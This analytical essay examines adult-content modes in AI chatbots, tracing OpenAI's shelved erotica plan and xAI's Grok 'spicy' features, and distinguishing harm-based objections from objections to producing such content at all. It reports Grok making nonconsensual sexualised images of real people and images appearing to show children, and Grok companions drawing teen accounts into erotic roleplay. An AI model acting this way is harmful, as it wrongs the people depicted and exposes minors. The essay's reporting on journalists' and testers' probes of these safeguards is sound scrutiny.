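# Adult-content modes in AI systems and the objection that such content should not be produced at all

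## What is an adult-content mode, and who objects to one they never have to use?

An adult-content mode is a setting or product tier in which an AI system produces sexual content for users it treats as adults. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began adding such features to its chatbot Grok in mid-2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced erotica for verified adults in October 2025 and shelved the plan in March 2026. Defenders of these modes usually argue that adults may read what they like and that nobody has to switch the mode on. Critics mostly worry about children, people whose photographs are used to make sexual images, and users who come to depend on a chatbot. Others think a company should not make the material at all, whoever asks for it.

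Suppose three adults use the same chatbot. Helen wants it to write an explicit love story about two characters she made up. Omar never wants to see anything of the sort. Ruth thinks no company should write such stories for anyone. The company then adds a switch, off by default, that only adults can turn on. Helen turns it on and gets her story. Omar and Ruth leave it off, and the chatbot behaves as before for both of them. Omar has what he wanted, but Ruth still objects because the company now writes erotica for any adult who wants it.

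Ruth objects to the stories even though nobody makes her read them. She does not accept that a complaint counts only when it concerns what happens to the person making it.

Even Omar gets what he wants only as long as the content stays where Helen asked for it. A story in a private chat mostly stays there, but images spread more easily. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 sexualised pictures from Grok were conspicuous on Musk's social network X, where people who had never asked Grok for anything could come across them.

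### Preferences and objections

Omar has a personal preference, which is one about his own life. Ruth has what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an external preference, which is one about what other people have or do. Dworkin doubted that external preferences should count when a society decides what to allow. They can favour a thing as well as oppose it, so Helen has one too if she also wants other adults to be free to read erotica.

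Many external preferences are slight, like a wish that the neighbours would paint their door another colour. Ruth's is an other-regarding moral commitment, meaning that she believes certain conduct is wrong when others do it, whether or not it affects her. Such commitments are ordinary. People object to child labour in factories on other continents, for example, without being affected by it themselves.

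The factory has victims, however, and Ruth may not be able to name anyone harmed by the adult-content mode. A harm objection rests on damage to identifiable people, such as users, minors or people depicted. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) raised several such objections in its January assessment of Grok. It found that the app's companion characters engaged in erotic roleplay, that explicit content reached teenagers' accounts, and that push notifications drew users back into sexual scenarios. xAI could in principle answer these objections by fixing those faults.

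A production objection is the view that making adult content is wrong even if it harms no identifiable person. A harm objection would disappear if no minor ever got access, no user became dependent, and no character resembled a living person. Someone who would still think the company was doing something wrong under those conditions has a production objection, which better safeguards can't resolve.

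People do not always separate the objection that adult content harms users from the objection that it should not be produced at all. When OpenAI loosened its written rules on erotica in February 2025, the pop-culture site Fandom Pulse ran a hostile post, *ChatGPT Bows To Pornographers In New OpenAI Update, Allowing "Erotica And Gore"*. Its writer called the people who wanted the change "addicts", which suggests a concern about harm to users. But he also treated the permission itself as an ethical lapse, and granted only that OpenAI kept some standard, "albeit a low one", by still refusing sexual content about minors. This is a single polemical post, so it can't show how many people share the writer's view.

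Ruth's objection can also be more or less firm. She might accept the mode if the money from it paid for something she cared about more. Or she might hold a protected value, which its holder says nobody should trade for any amount of another good. A company can hope to bargain with her only in the first case.

### Four kinds of content

Much of the public argument runs on loose labels. In June 2026 Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that "NSFW" ("not safe for work") uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That label alone does not tell a reader how much of the traffic is written roleplay, how much is pictures, or whom the pictures show. At least four things can hide under it:

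- Written erotica about invented adults. Erotica here means sexually explicit written fiction or conversation, so it takes in both Helen's story and roleplay with a chatbot character.
- Sexual images and video of invented adults.
- Sexual images and video of real people without their consent, including ordinary photographs that somebody has used an AI system to "undress".
- Sexual material involving minors, in any medium. The usual abbreviation is CSAM, for child sexual abuse material.

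The dispute about adult autonomy concerns erotica and images of invented adults. OpenAI planned to offer only written erotica, with no sexual images, voice or video, according to El Español's *El 'Modo adulto' de ChatGPT no podrá generar pornografía* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. xAI offered sexual imagery early, through a paid "spicy" setting in Grok's video generator, which Adarsh described in August 2025 in *Grok's 'Spicy' Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images*.

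Hardly anyone defends sexual images of real people made without their consent, or sexual material involving minors. Even the company facing the most accusations over such images condemns them. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*, and on 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its affiliates. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes the company's response that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and that neither this content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent have any place in Grok. Both sides agree that such images are unacceptable, but they dispute whether the company did enough to prevent them and told the truth about its safeguards.

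The labels still mislead people. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the companies had treated the lack of safeguards as a selling point and promoted it as "spicy mode". Someone who knows that phrase only from the lawsuits will think an adult-content mode is a tool for abusing photographs, and will struggle to see what Helen is asking for.

The agreement about minors helps Ruth's case. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules of February 2025 classed only sexual content involving minors as "prohibited", while erotica and gore were "sensitive" and allowed in suitable contexts. The clause on minors, which Fandom Pulse reproduced, covered such content "whether fictional or real". OpenAI's rule was therefore to refuse a sexual story about a fictional child, even if nobody could point to a victim. One can defend that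 rule on grounds of harm, for instance by arguing that abusers could use such stories to groom real children, but many people would want the rule even if that argument failed. So a developer that rejects Ruth's view of erotica can hardly reject the idea that some content should not be made for anyone, and it has to explain why Helen's story is permitted.

Written erotica about a living celebrity doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds, and neither does a sexual image that an adult requests of himself. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists altering "a real person's image or likeness" into a sexual context as a privacy violation and states no exception for a person who consents.

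### Where a developer can put a rule

A chatbot may refuse to write something for several different reasons. The reason matters because only some rules can be adjusted at a user's request. Following Helen's request through the system helps show the difference.

A user's account carries settings before she types anything, and one of them may depend on her age. Age assurance is any method of establishing that a user is an adult. It covers age verification, which checks age against evidence such as an identity document or a facial estimate, and age prediction, which infers from account data and behaviour whether a user is probably under 18. OpenAI already sorts accounts this way to restrict them. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* explains that ChatGPT applies its teenage safeguards when a user's stated, verified or predicted age is under 18, and that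 the safeguards are tied to the account, not the device. An adult-content mode would use the same sorting to loosen limits for adults.

The system instructions come next. They are text that the developer places before the conversation and that users do not normally see. A developer can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model. Investigators are also likely to examine them. Virginia alleges that Grok's system instructions contained inadequate restrictions on sexually explicit material and were too permissive towards requests involving minors, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026).

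Filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that score Helen's request before the model answers it and score the answer before she sees it. SpaceX says it filters both requests and answers, IBTimes UK reports. A filter can also trigger action against an account. Under measures that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, when ChatGPT detects a request for CSAM, it ends the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may suspend the user. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* gave the suspension as 24 hours, but Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reported that OpenAI had set no standard length. It also reported that the measures cover personal accounts on the web and mobile apps but not voice mode or business workspaces, which shows that a company can forbid something in all its products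 and still enforce the ban differently in each.

The model itself sits between the filters. During training, the developer rewards some replies and discourages others until the model tends to produce the kind described in the developer's written behaviour rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

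Training produces tendencies, so a model's conduct can differ from its written rules. The February 2025 Spec barred the model from generating erotica except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other appropriate contexts. Fandom Pulse took the word "creative" to mean that users could now write full-on pornography. Later that year, a user on OpenAI's community forum started a thread titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." He complained that ChatGPT had told him it would never allow explicit content again, despite the company's announcement. A chatbot is not a reliable source on its maker's plans, but the complaint does show how little a user can learn from the written rule about what the model will produce. Models can also be more permissive than intended. A Reuters report carried by CNA in April 2026 found that xAI's curbs had slowed the flow of abusive images from Grok but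 had not stopped it.

OpenAI's Model Spec also determines who can change a rule. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them, businesses that build on the models give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a report on the October 2026 revision. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) explains that in this version, root-level rules come only from the Spec, users can override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults.

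Per-user steerability is each user's ability to adjust an AI system's behaviour in her own conversations. A platform-wide rule is one the developer applies to all users, and no user setting can change it. For example, xAI said in January 2026 that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to every user on X, including paying subscribers. Helen and Omar need only per-user steerability, but Ruth is asking for a platform-wide rule, which would prevent Helen from turning on adult content.

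OpenAI has given a reason for leaving many decisions to users. It wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a sensible worry about models second-guessing the people they work for. It is less useful for deciding what belongs at the root level, because OpenAI writes those rules itself and makes a moral decision whether or not it puts erotica there.

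### Where the two companies stand in December 2026

ChatGPT has no adult-content mode. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that OpenAI had left the project without a launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica still applied. No report of a launch has followed.

Grok remains the permissive system. SpaceXSI's use policy, in force since 14 August, bans undressing real people, pornographic likenesses, sexualising children and anything illegal where the user lives, but does not ban sexual content about invented adults. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, cover Grok outside X and warn that some features, settings and prompts may lead to "sexual situations" in the output. They allow users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18, and promise minors the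 safeguards that "applicable law" requires. Oregon and Virginia are seeking financial penalties and court orders against the practices they allege.

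## What did OpenAI promise adults, and why did it shelve the plan?

In May 2024, nearly two years before it gave up the plan, OpenAI first told the public that ChatGPT might one day produce sexual content. One of the six rules in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) was that models should not respond with NSFW material. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reproduced the definition, which covered anything out of place "in a conversation in a professional setting", such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. In a comment beneath the rule, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content in age-appropriate contexts through ChatGPT and the API, which other businesses use to build on its models. Quartz noted that some commentators took this to mean pornography was on the way, although OpenAI's own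 example of acceptable NSFW content was a song lyric with a curse word.

Workplace norms are a strange standard for a chatbot that people also use at home. They exclude both love scenes and curse words as bad manners, regardless of whether either harms anyone. The rule did fit one of the three objectives OpenAI then set for its models, to "reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and the law. A company with that objective has a reason to listen to Ruth if enough people share her view, even if it thinks she is mistaken.

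By February 2025 OpenAI had dropped social norms from its goals. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the goals as empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and keeping OpenAI's "license to operate". The company also embraced "intellectual freedom" and wrote that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model was not causing significant harm. The announcement does not mention erotica. Freedom to discuss any idea doesn't obviously include having the model write explicit fiction, since people can discuss sex without writing any fiction.

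### The February 2025 rules

The Spec itself had to be more definite. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) sorted the content its models should not freely produce into three classes:

- Prohibited content, which the model must never produce, even by translating or editing a text that the user supplies. Sexual content involving minors is the only entry. OpenAI wrote that it kept the class this small "to maximize freedom for our users".
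- Restricted content, such as weapon-making instructions and sensitive personal data. The model may in some cases rework such material when the user supplies it, but a historical or educational purpose does not justify producing more.
- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may produce where the context makes it appropriate.

OpenAI's February rules did not allow Helen's story, although Fandom Pulse's reading of the exception for "creative" contexts would have. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train. The model may refuse or write a non-explicit version, but an explicit version violates the rules. Helen's request is hardly different. It is unclear what the "creative" exception did allow. OpenAI may have had in mind a frank scene in a serious novel, but it gave no example of one.

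OpenAI made its offer to people like Helen in another comment under the rule. It wrote that it was exploring how to let users and developers generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. The only reason it gave there for changing the rule was that many of them had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first Spec. It would still draw "a hard line" against harmful uses such as revenge porn and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people.

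### Altman's promise

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow more in December as the company extended its age checks, including "erotica for verified adults", as quoted by Futurism. He tied this to the principle of "treat adult users like adults". He also claimed, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, that OpenAI had dealt with enough of the "serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT to relax its restrictions.

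The word "erotica" drew more attention than Altman had expected, and he posted again the next day. He explained that it was only one example of a wider freedom for adults. OpenAI would still put teenagers' safety ahead of their freedom, refuse things that harm others, and treat users in a mental-health crisis differently from other users. But he said the company was not "the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to draw boundaries similar to those society sets with R-rated films. When one user complained of wanting to be treated as an adult without also getting an erotic mode, Altman replied that people would get such content only if they asked for it.

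That reply is enough for Omar, but not for Ruth. She is asking OpenAI not to write erotica, which is different from asking it to stop Helen from writing it or buying it in a bookshop. A painter who turns down a commission for a nude isn't policing anyone's morals. The film comparison doesn't answer Ruth's objection either, because a rating determines who may watch a film, not whether the studio should have made it.

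OpenAI could answer that Helen is the author and ChatGPT is only her pen, so blocking certain words would mean supervising her. But Altman did not argue this, and OpenAI words its rules as limits on what "the assistant" may generate, which makes the company look more like the painter than the pen-maker.

If ChatGPT had been so dangerous for some users that it needed tighter restrictions, people would want to know how OpenAI had established that it no longer was. He also left that question open, and his posts included no figures.

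### What the mode would have allowed

The mode never launched, so information about its limits comes from Altman's posts, the Spec and what OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Journal, also reported that the mode would be limited to text. An unnamed OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the planned content was smut rather than pornography. That choice of word may matter for a company's reputation. Leaving out pictures would not address Ruth's objection, which is to the stories.

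Altman had promised the mode to "verified" adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the system OpenAI was building relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. Age prediction judges whether a user is probably over 18 without verifying their age.

Thirteen days after Altman's first post, OpenAI published a new version of the Spec that kept the ban on erotica (OpenAI, 2025). By then the company had replaced "creative" with "artistic" among the excepted contexts, which looks slightly narrower. The Spec still classed an explicit version of the train story as a violation and still included the comment about a grown-up mode. A flat refusal was no longer among the approved answers to the train request. The model was now supposed to decline the explicit version and offer one that was "non-graphic but still steamy".

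A less visible change in the rules' authority mattered more for an adult mode. In February the ban on erotica had the same authority as the ban on sexual content involving minors. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed its top level of authority "Root" and placed it above the "System" level to clarify which rules nobody can override in any conversation. The October version puts the ban on sexual content involving minors at Root level and the ban on erotica at System level. OpenAI could therefore lift the erotica ban for chosen accounts through its own instructions to the model, while users and outside developers could not. An adult mode needs this arrangement, although OpenAI explained the new levels in general terms and did not mention erotica.

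The October version also added a Root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Because Root outranks System, ChatGPT would still have had to follow this section with erotica switched on. That is easy when a user wants a story about two invented lovers, but much harder in a roleplay where the chatbot itself plays the lover, because the user has asked for a kind of closeness that the model is supposed to be careful with.

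Even without an adult mode, the rules allowed ChatGPT to produce explicit text in one case. A user could paste in a sex scene of her own and ask the model to translate, summarise or correct it, as long as the model added nothing explicit. OpenAI reasoned that reworking a text someone already has adds very little risk of harm. Although that reasoning is about harm, the resulting rule draws the line where Ruth might want it, between making erotica and handling what someone else has made.

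### Two delays and a halt

OpenAI did not launch the mode in December and moved it to the first quarter of 2026. On 18 December, the company added a section on users under 18 to the Spec, and said in its post about the update that it was in the early stages of rolling out age prediction. Altman had linked the launch to fuller age checks, which were not finished in December, the month he had named. The unfinished checks alone could explain the first delay.

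Near the end of the first quarter, the feature still hadn't launched. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that people inside OpenAI had been debating whether to scrap it altogether. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this the next day, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report.

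OpenAI told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web, that it first wanted to study over a longer period how explicit chats and attachment to a chatbot affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that the company cited a lack of hard data. This seems to conflict with Altman's claim in October that the mental-health problem was sufficiently under control. The two statements can both be true if they concern different dangers. A model may have become better at detecting suicidal users while nobody knows how months of erotic roleplay affect healthy ones. But OpenAI needed to know about the effects of roleplay too before launching the mode, and it had announced the month of the launch without that evidence.

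On the day of the Financial Times report, OpenAI published its essay on how it writes the Model Spec. It wrote that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. It described the chapter "Stay in bounds" as containing hard rules against "concrete real-world safety risks". The ban on erotica is in that chapter in the October version, but OpenAI has never explained in the Spec which safety risk an erotic story about consenting adults presents.

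### Who objected, and to what

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on the plan, and all eight members opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Engadget and by The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

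These are harm objections. If good studies showed that users did not become dependent, and if the age checks worked, the advisers' stated reasons would lose their force. Some advisers may also have objected to producing such content at all, but they would naturally speak about health because OpenAI had set up the council to advise on what healthy interactions with AI look like. The council also came late to the decision. Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* notes that OpenAI announced the council on the same day that Altman promised the mode.

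The age checks were a separate problem and raised another objection about harm. Their reported error rates were around 10 or 12 per cent. A better system could lower those rates, but Ruth's objection would remain even if the checks made no errors.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than they had expected to make them produce it reliably. The Next Web reports that when they used training data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenes of bestiality and incest, which proved difficult to filter out. These illegal themes are harder to classify as an engineering fault, because that depends on what the model should produce. A story about incest between two invented adults has no more victims than Helen's love story, and it is generally legal to describe a crime in fiction, as detective novels do.

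A model that writes incest scenes unasked might also write scenes with children, and a user who wanted a love story could be distressed by the result. OpenAI may have been worried about these harms. But if its engineers simply thought that ChatGPT should not write incest scenes for anyone, they held a production objection while building an erotica product. They would then have agreed with Ruth that a company may refuse to make some fiction that harms nobody, and disagreed with her only about which fiction.

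Some employees questioned whether the project served the company's mission, which is to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) for the benefit of humanity. Of the reported causes, this comes closest to an objection to producing such content at all, because it would still apply if age checks were perfect and studies were reassuring. But it need not be a moral objection, since an engineer can think erotica is harmless and still resent spending months on it. According to Business Today's summary, employees also worried about emotional dependence and exposure of minors. Staff probably had several kinds of objection, and the reports don't show how many people held each.

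The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". According to the newspaper, she had opposed the mode and doubted that OpenAI could keep adult content away from teenagers, which again are concerns about harm. Da Costa's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* lists her firing among the signs of conflict inside the company. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised there. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that she was fired for opposing the mode.

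Some investors questioned the plan on business grounds. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that these investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web, and in the same week it had listed those suits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

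But a company's reputation suffers only if people disapprove of what it does. Some of the people whose disapproval investors feared would be parents worried about their children, and others would presumably be people like Ruth. Even an investor who disagrees with Ruth has reason to consider her objection if he expects enough customers to share it. OpenAI never answered her argument, but it may have treated her objection as a business risk.

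### Which reason decided it

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, and the order of events offers some support for this. The advisers objected unanimously in January, but OpenAI kept working on the plan. It stopped in the same week that it closed Sora, its video generator, while executives were cutting what AFP called peripheral projects. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, and its closure involved no dispute about erotica.

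There is also a case that concerns about harm contributed to the decision. If the age checks and filters had worked in December, OpenAI might have launched before investors lost patience. The causes also overlapped, since a lawsuit over a death is both a claim about harm and a financial risk. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal, and they may well give most weight to the reason they themselves argued for.

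OpenAI has not ruled out returning to the idea. It updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, and the release notes list clearer principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers, guidance on false premises and some smaller edits, but no change to the rule on erotica. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published the same day, announced a separate version of ChatGPT for users OpenAI believes are under 18. Altman had promised more protection for teenagers and more freedom for adults, but so far OpenAI has added the protection and not introduced the erotica.

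## What did xAI allow in Grok, and on what terms?

Unlike OpenAI, which wrote rules and promised erotica but never released it, xAI added sexual features to Grok in the summer of 2025. Musk gave his clearest account of what they were supposed to allow months later, in January 2026, during an international scandal over Grok's pictures.

xAI's new owner, SpaceX, renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. Its current rules therefore use the abbreviation SpaceXSI.

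### Ani and the "spicy" setting

In July 2025, xAI added companions to the Grok app, animated characters that talk with the user and keep the same personality over time. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious female character who would strip on command, as Business Insider (2025) reported.

Common Sense Media tested the companions between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that they worked partly like a game. Users raised their "relationship level" by spending time with a character and doing things it liked, and unlocked clothing for it by keeping up a streak. The characters also acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

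Unlike Helen's love story, a conversation with a companion has no set end, and xAI gave users reasons to keep coming back. Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously. It described the companions and the looser limits on sexual material as part of a push to make Grok relevant, and reported that the company ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks.

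xAI introduced the "spicy" setting in August 2025 with Grok Imagine, its image and short-video generator. According to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos*, an xAI employee wrote in a since-deleted post that the setting could "do nudity". Early users could get nudity, though with slight difficulty. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described the setting as allowing partial adult nudity and sexually suggestive content.

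A proposed class action filed in California in January 2026 alleges that Grok's "Spicy Mode" almost always showed a woman naked from the waist up, even when the user had not requested a nude image (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*).

Grok Imagine also accepted requests to depict real people from the start. PetaPixel noted that users could generally depict celebrities, with some extra restrictions. Because the same tool offered nudity, xAI had to rely on its safeguards to prevent nude images of real people.

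### Who could use them, and at what price

Grok was open to users aged 13 and over, and xAI largely took their word for their age. Common Sense Media found that Grok's website did not check ages at all. The mobile app asked users for their age at sign-up, and the spicy setting reportedly asked for a year of birth, so a 14-year-old who lied could get the same access as an adult.

Teenagers who gave their real age were supposed to get a version with fewer features: ordinary chat, voice modes for stories and trivia, and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. But in long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and allowed teenage users to engage in erotic roleplay. A better age check would not have prevented this, because these accounts already had the correct age.

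In *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, called for much stricter age checks on the explicit chatbot. The group also blames the pornography on X for enabling sex trafficking, so it may well want more than a working age check.

xAI's pricing did not separate adults from teenagers either. Free accounts had basic features with usage limits, while the paid plans, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy, allowed more image and video generation and more access to the companions. xAI initially sold the spicy setting to subscribers. According to Virginia's lawsuit, it opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025.

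Grok also has its own account on X, where it answers people publicly. Common Sense Media judged the content rules on that account weaker than those in the app. SpaceXSI's consumer terms do not cover the account. Where they do apply, they make parents responsible for everything a minor does with the service.

### What the written rules permitted

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 told customers they were free to use Grok "as you see fit" within a short list of limits. It banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising or exploiting children, and violating anyone's privacy. A picture of a real woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, so the ban on likenesses left room for much of what happened a year later, unless the company treated it as a breach of privacy.

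The company closed that gap with an express ban on undressing real people, which was in the policy by July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*, a record of changes in companies' terms. The version SpaceXSI put into force in August also bans placing a real person's likeness in any "intimate or sexual context". It no longer contains the words "as you see fit", although it still promises to "maximize your control".

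Neither version expressly permits sexual content about fictional adults. xAI's customers had to infer that it was allowed because the list of prohibitions didn't mention it, whereas OpenAI gave its readers a worked example about a couple on a train.

xAI's instructions to the model, which it published on the code-sharing site GitHub, were more direct. The version that drew criticism in January 2026 placed "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". That covers Helen's story and also much harsher ones. OpenAI's engineers had struggled to keep some illegal themes out of their model's erotica, but xAI allowed dark themes as long as the characters were adults.

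The same instructions gave the highest priority to refusing anyone who clearly intended to create or distribute sexual material about children, as Ars Technica reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* (2026). They also told Grok to assume good intent and that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage.

That advice is defensible for written fiction. People of 18 and 19 are teenagers, and many adults call grown women girls, so a model that refused at either word would turn away harmless requests. But wrongly refusing a story about adults only loses the user a few minutes, while Grok may produce child sexual abuse material if it assumes that a child in a photograph is an adult.

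In another line, xAI told Grok to "treat users as adults". Altman's principle was to treat adult users like adults. xAI's wording does not limit the instruction to adult users, which matters because the service accepts 13-year-olds.

### How Musk justified it

xAI had marketed Grok from the outset as a system that would answer "spicy questions" that most others reject, as Virginia's lawsuit points out. Two former employees told The Verge that the company lacked safety standards, and one of them said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He used the word himself when Britain threatened to act against X over Grok's images. He wrote that the country wanted "any excuse for censorship", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

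Musk gave his most specific defence in a post that Wired quoted in *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* (2026). He wrote that, with the NSFW setting on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films on Apple TV. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary with other countries' laws.

This permission was narrower than Grok's reputation suggests, since it excluded real people and full nudity. Altman had also made the comparison to R-rated films, and it has some merit, because it is odd to let a studio film a topless actress but ban AI images of an imaginary one. But in American cinemas an R rating also requires anyone under 17 to come with an adult, and Musk adopted the rule about what can be shown without a comparable check on who is watching.

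The standard also covers only pictures. Films offer no guidance on how long a companion should keep a lonely user talking, and Grok's instructions put no limit on dark or violent themes in fiction about adults. Musk's appeal to national law leaves another gap, because a company may have good reasons to decline lawful work. Ruth would say that xAI has such a reason, and Musk does not address her objection in his post.

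### From imaginary adults to real photographs

People had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since about June or July 2025, according to Common Sense Media, but the practice became widespread only at the end of December. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter images other people had posted on X. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Musk helped popularise the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini.

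Grok replied in public, so a user could have it send an altered picture to the woman it showed. Lawfare points out that every reply sent her another notification, so each image was also a new act of harassment. A private generator could have made the same picture, but it would not have notified her.

Two estimates of the scale circulated widely. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the Grok account's output on X over 24 hours and estimated that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, a figure The Decoder repeated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and longtime critic of Musk, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Virginia's attorney general cites a figure of 23,000 for those that appeared to depict children, while The Independent gives 25,000.

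Three million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour, well above Oh's figure. Both estimates could be right, because Oh studied a single day and the two analyses may have classified images differently. Belanger wrote that perhaps millions of people were harmed, but both estimates count images. Users could alter the same photograph many times, so the number of people may be much smaller.

Grok produced 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX's filings for its stock-market listing, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*. At that rate, 3 million images would be less than a thousandth of what Grok produced in 11 days, but even that small a share can wrong a very large number of people.

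### Blocks and restrictions

X's safety team first responded on 3 January. It blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal material, warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. The change could make abusers easier to trace through their payment details. But Common Sense Media accused the company of making money from the surge instead of stopping it, and Virginia later made the same allegation.

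On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day, according to DW. PBS reported that the Philippines was preparing its own block. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* describes the first two blocks as temporary bans that followed a backlash over realistic fake images of people. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, citing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own, citing reports of the same kinds of images. Both complaints concern the people depicted, and would be just as serious if Grok had never generated images of imaginary adults.

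On 14 January, as Bloomberg reported, xAI announced its X-wide block on editing real people into revealing clothing. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that xAI also stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, but only where such images are illegal. That follows Musk's principle of letting national law decide, but a woman's objection to a fake picture of herself doesn't depend on the country where somebody requests it.

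The restrictions worked only in part. On 15 January, Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing deepfakes fairly easily with a free account. In early February, Reuters journalists told Grok that the people in their photographs were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to any editing. In some cases they added that the person was a victim of abuse. Grok still produced sexualised images, while Meta's Llama declined. Because the journalists had disclosed the lack of consent, it is hard to blame this failure on users tricking Grok.

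In June, Wired also found old sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's site, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

### What sexual content was worth to the company

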